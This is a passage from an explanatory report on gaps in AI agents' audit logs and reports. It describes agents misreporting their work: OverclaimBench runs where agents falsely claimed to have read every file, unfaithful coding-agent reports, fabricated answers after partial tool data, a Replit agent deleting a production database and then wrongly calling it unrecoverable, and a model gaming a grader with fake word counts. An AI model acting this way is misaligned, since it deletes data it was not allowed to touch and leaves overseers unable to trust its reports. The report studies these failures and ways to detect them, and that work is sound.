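Microsoft's response is known mainly through Korman. By his account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him on 2 August that it would complete a fix by 17 August. He says it declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, explaining that customers would receive the fix automatically and didn't need to do anything. On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already presented the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024.

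Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test after the fix, and the new audit record listed the files. That is good evidence that the fix works for new requests, but it doesn't help an investigator reading an older log. Korman did not measure how many entries were missing, so his claim that any company using Copilot "probably" has a wrong log is a guess. Still, because entries may be missing, a blank in an older log doesn't establish that Copilot accessed no files.

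Microsoft's reason for not issuing a CVE also doesn't account for how customers could have used the information. They had no software to update, but they could have stopped treating a missing log entry as evidence that Copilot hadn't opened a file. A one-sentence notice would have been enough: "This log may omit files that Copilot opened before 18 August 2025."

Hash chains wouldn't have revealed the gap, because nobody had altered the log. An independent list of opened files might have revealed it, but the ordinary file-access entries couldn't serve as one. Korman notes that when Copilot opens a file, the log shows a Copilot interaction instead of a normal file access by the user. He considers that design correct, but it left no second entry to check the Copilot entry against.

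### The privacy cost of logging more

More logging can close some gaps, but it also stores more about the people whose files and messages an agent handles. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if the fuller Copilot records show Copilot opened a file, even briefly during a search, the other side in a lawsuit might demand that file. A second log adds to the exposure. The one Dai and colleagues built took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

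Employees may also object to record-keeping. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier research in which records kept for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. The paper also warns that a full log may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. It proposes giving developers, auditors and affected people different views, all linked to the same action.

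Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event separately. An auditor who needs to examine three events out of a thousand receives the keys to those three and can't read the rest. This limit holds only while the operator cooperates with a limited audit. If a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the auditor can read everything in it. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that detailed logs can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, but does not establish which privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

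Checking for missing actions requires less detail than reconstructing them. An auditor can discover that the agent's log lacks the fifth email using only an identifier, a time and a recipient from the mail gateway, so the gateway doesn't have to keep the text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on who can read it and how long the company keeps it. For the same amount of personal data, a few fields from a second source will usually reveal more gaps than a longer version of the agent's own log.

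Some gaps aren't worth closing. The company could record its employees' phone calls to find out whether any of the five recipients had called a supplier about task 7. That would be excessive for checking a schedule change, when the record can list the recipients and the manager can ask them.

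## Whether agents disclose the gaps in their own reports

An agent may leave a gap out of its report because it doesn't know about the gap, or because it has enough information to know and still doesn't mention it. If the tracker refuses the agent's request for a list of webhooks and the agent's report doesn't mention connected programs, the agent has failed to disclose a gap that appears in its own log. The colleague's nightly script is an unlisted gap, which even an honest agent would omit because it doesn't know about the script.

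Most research on agents' reports measures the first kind of failure, because researchers can detect it by comparing a report with the session's log. A "known" gap here is one the model could have identified from text it had received. The comparison doesn't establish that the model noticed the gap or meant to hide it.

### OverclaimBench: claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compares what agents said they had read with what they had opened. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a large set of files to find planted defects.

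| Scenario | Files | Task | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | Describe the main risks in a billing service | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | Decide which security problems to fix first | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Decide whether a payments service is ready to ship | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 3 |
| Sprint planning | 519 | Turn a software team's backlog into a work plan | 3 |

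The agents could have finished every task. No tools were broken, and the researchers made sure each set of files fit in the proprietary models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, which gave them an obvious place to mention unread files.

The tests covered eight proprietary models, each in its maker's own command-line tool, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

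To measure coverage, a program counted a file as read if the model received at least one line of text that occurs only in that file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of unread files, and judged whether the report disclosed the gap.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 213, it made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap. It admitted the gap in the remaining 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and they make up 80.4% of the runs with unread files.

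| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Did not disclose the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55% | 30% | 85% |
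| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 96% |

The percentages are shares of each model's incomplete runs, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs it was reviewing and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

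Agents can also write caveats that show readers which work still needs attention. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder, and added, "The 113 unread carried/ proofs are the main gap in what I'm telling you."

#### What the false claims concealed

Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. An agent could therefore easily miss a serious problem in a file it hadn't read.

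| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 32.4% |
| The agent did not disclose the gap | 42.0% |
| The agent falsely claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| The agent admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had left 46 unopened, and the only planted defect it missed was in one of them.

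The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. An honest report is therefore not a sign of thorough work, but it lets the reader know to have someone check the rest.

#### Reviews shared among several agents

An agent can give parts of a review to subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested six of the models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

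With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, mainly because subagents got more of the work done.

Subagents may also make gaps harder for the main agent to detect. If a subagent reads half its files and replies "all files reviewed", the main agent may repeat the claim with no evidence that it is false. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behavior in Claude Opus 5, though their experiment doesn't separate such cases from the main agent's own false claims.

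#### Limits of the benchmark

The 80.4% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary work. The researchers chose large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

On the other hand, the coverage measure is lenient, because a file counts as read if the agent read even one line of it. Among the runs where every file counted as read, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. The benchmark couldn't classify any of those runs as misleading, even if the agent claimed to have read every file in full.

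The judge evaluated each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report had made a false claim or only left out the gap. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

### Unfaithful claims in everyday coding reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from real coding sessions in public software projects with the conversations and tool logs that preceded them. It found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

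This figure isn't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's 80.4%, which is a share of only the unfinished reviews. It also counts claims, so a report that left out a gap could pass as faithful. The most comparable figure from OverclaimBench is the 35.9% of all runs in which an agent falsely claimed full coverage. The tasks differ so much that the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

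To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Less often, it had misreported an observation (13.3%), given a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited work to the wrong place or version (8.3%). These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so subtler errors may be underrepresented.

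Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one session, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung when the user next tried it. The paper suggests reporting the test as it happened and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

When users challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

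### Why agents disclose refusals more often than truncation

Agents are more likely to disclose a gap when a tool makes it obvious. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail at a chosen point. They classified each final answer as correct, fabricated (stating a wrong or unsupported result) or an honest failure.

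| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns partial data as though it were complete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| The service requires a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

In one task, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750. The arithmetic was right for the rows it had, so no error message warned the agent or the reader.

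The 78.1% "honest failure" rate includes runs with no answer at all, so not every one of these agents explained that it had lacked permission. A denial also left agents with few ways to get the right answer, which raises the rates of both honest failure and fabrication. Among runs without a correct answer, agents still fabricated an answer more often after partial data (63%) than after a permission denial (16%).

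A second experiment kept the task, tool and timing the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a denial. This is better evidence that the content of the result affects how often agents fabricate.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of runs where the fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the tool call at most once. Partial data is harder to recognize as a fault than a permission error is, because half a sales table can easily look complete.

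*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a changed number or a list with an item missing. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the wrong value.

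Telling agents to be honest mainly helps with gaps they have noticed. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication after a permission denial fell from 15% to 6%, but when the data was partial, it went from 38% to 40%. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and they noticed wrong values about as often as before.

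The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped models from writing out their reasoning, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. But Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without that training. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first experiment took away a model's reasoning while the second compared different models.

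An unread file in OverclaimBench is harder for an agent to notice than a refusal but easier than a truncated result. An agent that skips 59 files gets no error message, so it has to compare the list of files with the ones it opened to notice the gap. This may be one reason so few agents disclosed it.

| Gap in the tracker record | What the agent has received | What could lead to a caveat |
|---|---|---|
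| The tracker refused to list webhooks | An error message | The agent reports the message. |
| The agent read back only 8 of the 12 dates | A list of 12 tasks and 8 results | The agent compares the two before it writes. |
| A search returned 50 tasks without stating that more existed | A result that looks complete | The agent or harness knows the tool's limit. |
| A colleague's script copies the tracker every night | Nothing | Somebody else tells the agent or the manager. |

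OverclaimBench mostly measures gaps like the one in the second row, and the fault-injection experiments cover the first and third. None of these tests measures how often a record omits something like the nightly script. An agent could therefore score perfectly for honesty on all of them and still leave out the effects that matter most to the manager.

### The opposite error: reporting a limit that isn't there

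In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. According to a post by Lemkin quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent then told him that restoring the database was impossible and that it had destroyed all the earlier versions. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). The company changed the agent to search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

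An agent that admits to a disaster can still exaggerate it, and a false caveat can do as much harm as a missing one. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could have restored. The agent should have separated what it had seen from what it had assumed. It could have written, "The agent deleted the database. It has not tried to restore it or checked the documentation on rollbacks."

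Models can also confess to faults they may not have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that the researchers hadn't trained them to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without being trained to. Still, the difference between the models suggests that some admit faults more readily than others, whether or not they have them.

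Punishing only false claims could make this worse, because the safest report would then claim almost nothing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error, but also the accurate information about the other six places. The paper proposes testing whether a scoring method can tell an accurate report from an overstated one and from an overly hedged one.

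### Training models to report their own shortcomings

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to overclaim. A grader that sees only the final report may rate one that looks complete above one with a disclosed gap. The agent would then learn to say it has finished even when it hasn't. They didn't test this explanation.

OpenAI has tried to separate the incentive to report honestly from the incentive to do well on the task. In its 2025 work on "confessions", a model completes a task and then writes a separate report on how well it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and confessing to cheating doesn't reduce the reward the model earned for the task.

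Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect training models to confess to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. If it learns to maximise its reward, it will learn to fake the solution. Suppose it then has a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a false confession, but a 90% chance of having a true confession confirmed, because it can point to evidence of the fake. Confessing honestly then earns more reward. The argument works whenever the grader is more likely to confirm a true confession than to accept a false one.

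They tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task called for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate during training, eventually reaching almost 100% accuracy. In its confession about the letter, the model admitted that it hadn't met the word counts.

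The confession has a list of objectives, with a verdict on each, and a section for uncertainties. For the schedule change, it might look like this:

| Objective | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move the due dates of 12 tasks | Met | The agent read back all 12 dates. |
| Email the new schedule to five people | Unsure | The server did not confirm the fifth email. |
| Find out which programs receive the dates | Not met | The tracker refused to list webhooks. |

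The third row appears only if somebody treats finding those programs as an objective. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly when asked about a fault but not volunteer one nobody thought to ask about. They also found that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so deliberately. A model that mistakes half a sales table for the whole one is confused in this sense, so confession training may help least with truncated results.

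After training, models that had misbehaved were generally more likely to say so clearly. But results appeared to get worse on a test of whether a model deliberately performs badly, mostly because models admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the tests didn't involve change records.

Smyth and colleagues give reason to think that honesty learned on one kind of task may not carry over to another. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to reduce the kind of false claims that an earlier model, o3, had made. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The benchmark covered only the agents' ordinary reports, not confessions, so this result doesn't show that confessions fail.

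Two other papers change who writes the confession or when, though neither method would help with the nightly script. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate "honest persona", stored in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model works, so developers can make the persona as cautious as they like without affecting that work. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trains agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

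### The agent, the harness or a checker

A harness can write some caveats without relying on the model's honesty. In OverclaimBench, an ordinary program worked out which files each agent had read. A harness could run a similar program and add a line to the report that the agent couldn't remove or soften: "The agent opened 41 of the 100 files. A list of the other 59 is attached."

The program needs a list of what the agent was supposed to cover. That list is easy to get for a folder of 100 files, but the harness has no list of the programs connected to a tracker. The program also needs the subagents' logs, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately because each command-line tool stored them differently.

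A harness can correctly log that an agent opened a file, but even a full log shows only what the model received, not whether it checked the text properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with an error, some reports restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it. These reports claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

Alternatively, the agent can write the report and a checker can compare it with the log. FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim against the records. Out of 100 unfaithful claims, it would find about 87 and raise roughly nine false alarms. Given only a general request to find unfaithful claims, the same model would find about 60 and raise about 16 false alarms.

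In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a particular file. The command normally creates that file, and the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector rejected it because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The stricter standard may be better for a change record, because the agent had only inferred that the file existed and could have said so.

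The same researchers annotated the reports used to measure accuracy, and they acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector also checks only the claims in a report, so it wouldn't flag a report that lists 12 edits correctly but omits the refused request for webhooks. To catch that omission, a checker has to start from the log and look for each refusal in the report.

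Kaynar and colleagues built a checker that runs during the task and before the final answer. It uses ordinary code where it can, for example to test whether a number in the answer appears in any tool result. An early version, which asked a model to judge whether each answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The later version reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

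With partial data, however, it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The part that supervises the agent's steps responds to errors, and partial data doesn't produce one. The part that checks the final answer can also miss the gap, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows in the log.

| Who writes the caveat | What this does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Explains the possible harm and whom to ask | Gaps it doesn't notice or chooses not to mention, and it may invent limits |
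| The harness | Lists refusals, unread files, known cut-offs and unconfirmed requests | Anything outside its log, and what a gap means for the reader |
| The agent, with a checker | Catches claims that the log contradicts | Omissions, unless the checker starts from the log, and anything the log lacks |

The best arrangement is probably the division of fields between harness and agent described earlier, plus a checker that compares the agent's text with the log. For the tracker, the result might be:

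- **From the harness:** "The tracker refused the agent's request for a list of webhooks at 10:16."
- **From the agent:** "A program that bills by due date may have received the new dates. A workspace administrator can find out."
- **From the checker:** "The agent also wrote that no other programs were affected. Nothing in the log supports this."

The agent should correct or remove the third claim before the manager sees the record. If it doesn't, the checker's note should stay beside the claim.

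No published experiment seems to have tested this combination, so its benefit is a reasonable guess based on the separate results. It also requires more computation than letting the agent write everything. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, supervising the agent's steps added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps.

For risky operations, an ordinary script can both make the change and record it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents should leave critical tasks, such as updating a database, to scripts that follow fixed steps. Such a script can log who changed what and when, and save the original state in an "undo file". For the schedule change, the undo file would contain the 12 old dates. The manager could restore them without asking the agent whether that was possible, but would still need to find out whether any invoices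 had gone out.

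## How readers interpret caveats and silence

Suppose the tracker record lists the 12 new due dates and the five emails, then adds, "No forwarding was found." Every line is true, but the agent never looked for forwarding, and the manager will probably assume that somebody checked.

What a record leaves out also affects what readers think. If the record doesn't mention the billing program, the manager may never think of that program. If it lists all 12 edits and marks only tasks 11 and 12 "not read back", the manager may conclude that the agent read back the other ten. Psychologists have studied similar situations with lists of car faults and with news headlines.

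### What people attribute to "all other problems"

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people would notice when large parts of a fault tree were missing. They used a tree for a car that fails to start.

In the experiment, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe in *Facts vs. Fears*, students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the tree had caused. One group of 93 saw six named branches plus "All Other Problems". Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

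| Cause | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other", if consistent with the full tree | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

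Cars still fail for a reason whose branch has been removed from the diagram, so that branch's share should move to "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram blamed starting, ignition and mischief for 39 of every 100 delays. When those branches were missing, "all other problems" rose by only about six delays per 100, and most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system.

A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought it was less common overall for cars to fail to start. A manager who reads a short list of effects might likewise underestimate how much the change did in total.

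Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, also underestimated what a shortened tree left out. The 16 who saw the shortened tree attributed 21.5 delays to "all other problems", while the estimates of 13 colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and comparable students moved 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

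The figures in the last row of the table come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, so they are not real failure rates. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on which causes a list names, but it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or might find the tree credible enough to assume it includes everything important. Failure to think of the causes had a broad effect and unclear categories added to it, but the tree's credibility explained none of the low estimates.

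The remedy depends on the explanation. A warning that the list is incomplete might be enough if readers trust the list too much, but it won't help them think of what is missing if they can't do so already. The second explanation fits the original experiment, in which the students had received such a warning.

In a change record, "Other effects may have occurred" is like the "all other problems" category. It is accurate, but it doesn't help the manager think of the billing program. The manager may also give it less thought than the students gave their category, since nobody is asking the manager for an estimate. A better caveat names a kind of effect: "The agent could not check whether any program that bills by due date received the new dates." The agent can write this without knowing whether such a program exists.

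Naming an effect can also make it seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can do this, whatever the evidence. They cite scientists who publicly raised remote risks of recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different sources, and soon regretted it as people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

The writer therefore has to choose which effects to name. People who saw the shortened trees shifted much of the blame from the missing branches to the remaining ones. If a record names only a chat channel, the manager may worry about chat messages and overlook invoices. It is probably safer to name broad kinds of effect with different consequences, such as effects on programs that issue documents and on people who make plans, and to keep the catch-all line for the rest.

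### How warnings affect unmarked headlines

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so many false stories had no label. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether warnings on some headlines made the unmarked ones more believable.

A mathematical model shows that even a perfectly logical reader would trust unmarked headlines more when false ones sometimes carry warnings. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines and expects half of them to be true. The reader also believes that fact-checkers have examined 40 of them, chosen at random, and never make mistakes. About 20 of those 40 would be false and have warnings. Of the 80 headlines left unmarked, about 50 would be true, so the reader's confidence in an unmarked headline rises from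 50% to 62.5%.

Now suppose the fact-checkers also mark the 20 headlines they have found to be true. The 60 unmarked headlines are all unchecked, and 30 of them are true. The reader's confidence that an unmarked headline is true returns to 50%, because a missing label is no longer evidence about whether a headline is true.

#### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 5,271 American participants recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines had Facebook's "disputed" label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for unlabeled false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

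These effects are small, perhaps because some people didn't notice or understand the label. But the rise for unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the fall for marked ones. Among participants asked what a missing label meant, 21.5% thought somebody had checked and verified the headline.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people decided whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media. The researchers replaced the discreet label with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. They also added a group that saw "TRUE" on some of the true headlines.

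| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, marked "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

The percentages show how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline. When only warnings were used, people became more willing to share the unmarked headlines. When some true headlines were also marked, that willingness fell slightly instead.

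The effect occurred even though the researchers had explained the labels. They told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and they told the group with warnings only that an unmarked headline could be either true or unchecked. Afterwards, 38.3% of that group said they thought the unmarked headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% of the group with both labels.

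Many of these readers were reasoning quite well. With warnings alone, each person saw 20 unmarked headlines, of which 16 were true, so an unmarked headline was more likely to be true than a typical one. The problem was that the four false unmarked headlines also became more believable. Telling readers to be more careful would not have shown them which four were false.

Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they cover too few of the false headlines. In the second experiment, a warning reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while a missing warning raised it by 6.4 points. If warnings cover a share *f* of false headlines, the two effects balance when

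13.7 × *f* = 6.4 × (1 − *f*)

which gives *f* = 32%. Pennycook and colleagues similarly estimate that warnings would increase the overall spread of false headlines if fewer than about a third had one. They add that the effect on unmarked headlines may be weaker if readers believe that most headlines are never checked.

#### How reliable the effect is

The second experiment replicated the main result of the first with new participants and more headlines, which is reassuring, although the same team ran both. In the first experiment, the researchers abandoned their preregistered analysis because they learned it could be biased. They report that it gives much the same results. Both experiments used political headlines, and no participants actually shared anything.

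The direct effect of warnings has wider support. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed research on such labels and concluded that they work. This is evidence about labeled posts, so it doesn't show how reliably the labels affect unlabeled ones.

### Applying the headline results to change records

The closest parallel is a record that marks only some entries as uncertain. If the agent writes "not read back" beside tasks 11 and 12 and nothing beside the other ten, the manager is in much the same position as a reader who sees "FALSE" on a few headlines. The second experiment suggests marking both the tasks that were read back and those that were not: "The agent read back tasks 1 to 10. It did not read back tasks 11 and 12."

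This could make readers too suspicious of entries with no mark. In the group with both labels, people became less willing to share true headlines that were unmarked. In a change record, a suspicious reader would usually just check a due date unnecessarily, which seems acceptable. The agent can prevent the problem by marking every entry.

The parallel is weaker for an effect that the record doesn't mention, because readers can still see an unmarked headline, while the billing program appears nowhere in the record. The manager has to think of it unprompted, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that managers often won't.

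A manager who does think of billing can still be misled by a record that doesn't mention it. Suppose the manager believes there is a 30% chance that the billing program received the new dates, and that the agent would have noticed and reported this half the time. In 100 such cases, the program would receive the dates in 30, and the agent would report 15 of them. The other 85 records wouldn't mention billing, though the program would have received the dates in 15 of those cases. After reading a record that doesn't mention billing, the manager would therefore lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%.

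The agent's account can't list connected programs, so the agent would never have noticed, and the estimate should have stayed at 30%. The sentence "The agent could not check any connected program" corrects the manager's mistaken belief about what the agent could see. In theory, it should work as the "TRUE" labels did, by making silence uninformative. The experiments didn't test a sentence like this, and people who had heard the labelling rules still misread missing labels, so it may work less well in practice.

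A caveat also differs from a "FALSE" label because it leaves the question open, so it might have less effect on the entries around it. In both headline experiments, the effect on unmarked headlines was about a third of the direct effect, even though the second experiment's label was much more noticeable. If the same ratio held for caveats, a more prominent caveat would do both more good and more harm than a faint one. This is a guess based on two experiments that asked people different questions.

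The "FALSE" label reduced sharing more for headlines that suited a participant's politics (from 33.7% to 16.7%) than for those that didn't (from 26.0% to 14.7%). Participants did not resist warnings they had a reason to dislike, so a manager who hopes the schedule change will be easy to undo may still accept a caveat about invoices.

The surrounding entries can also affect how readers interpret a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Labelling a profile as written by AI lowered trust in it only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Readers might similarly notice a caveat that applies to one email out of five, but learn less from one that applies to all five.

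### Three ways to write about forwarding

The agent can't see whether any of the five recipients forwarded its email. Three short sentences might describe this without being strictly false, but readers may infer different things from them.

| Wording | What the manager may conclude | What the agent needs before using it |
|---|---|---|
| "Recipients may have forwarded this." | Forwarding is likely enough to mention. | A reason to think it likely |
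| "Forwarding cannot be seen from here." | The agent doesn't know, and could not have known. | Knowledge of the limit |
| "No forwarding was found." | Somebody looked, so forwarding is less likely. | A search that could have found it |

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody forwarded the email. The caveat "Forwarding cannot be seen from here" gives no reason to change that estimate, because the agent cannot observe forwarding and would write the same sentence whether or not it had happened.

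"No forwarding was found" should lower the manager's estimate that somebody forwarded an email if the agent ran a useful search. Suppose the estimate starts at 30% and the search would find 60% of forwarded emails. In 100 such cases, the search would find 18 of the 30 forwarded emails. Of the 82 cases where it found nothing, 12 would still involve forwarding, so the chance falls to about 15%. If nobody searched, it stays at 30%. The manager can't tell which happened, because the sentence leaves out who looked and where.

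"Recipients may have forwarded this" could mean a 2% chance or an 80% chance. The manager might reasonably suppose that the agent had a reason to single out forwarding. It may have seen a reply that copied in a supplier, or it may just have been cautious. If there is a reason, the record should give it: "Priya forwarded the last two schedules to a supplier, so she may have forwarded this one."

For the tracker record, the statement of a limit is the best of the three, but it still needs work. "From here" doesn't tell the manager whether another account could see more, and the sentence doesn't explain why forwarding matters. The agent could write:

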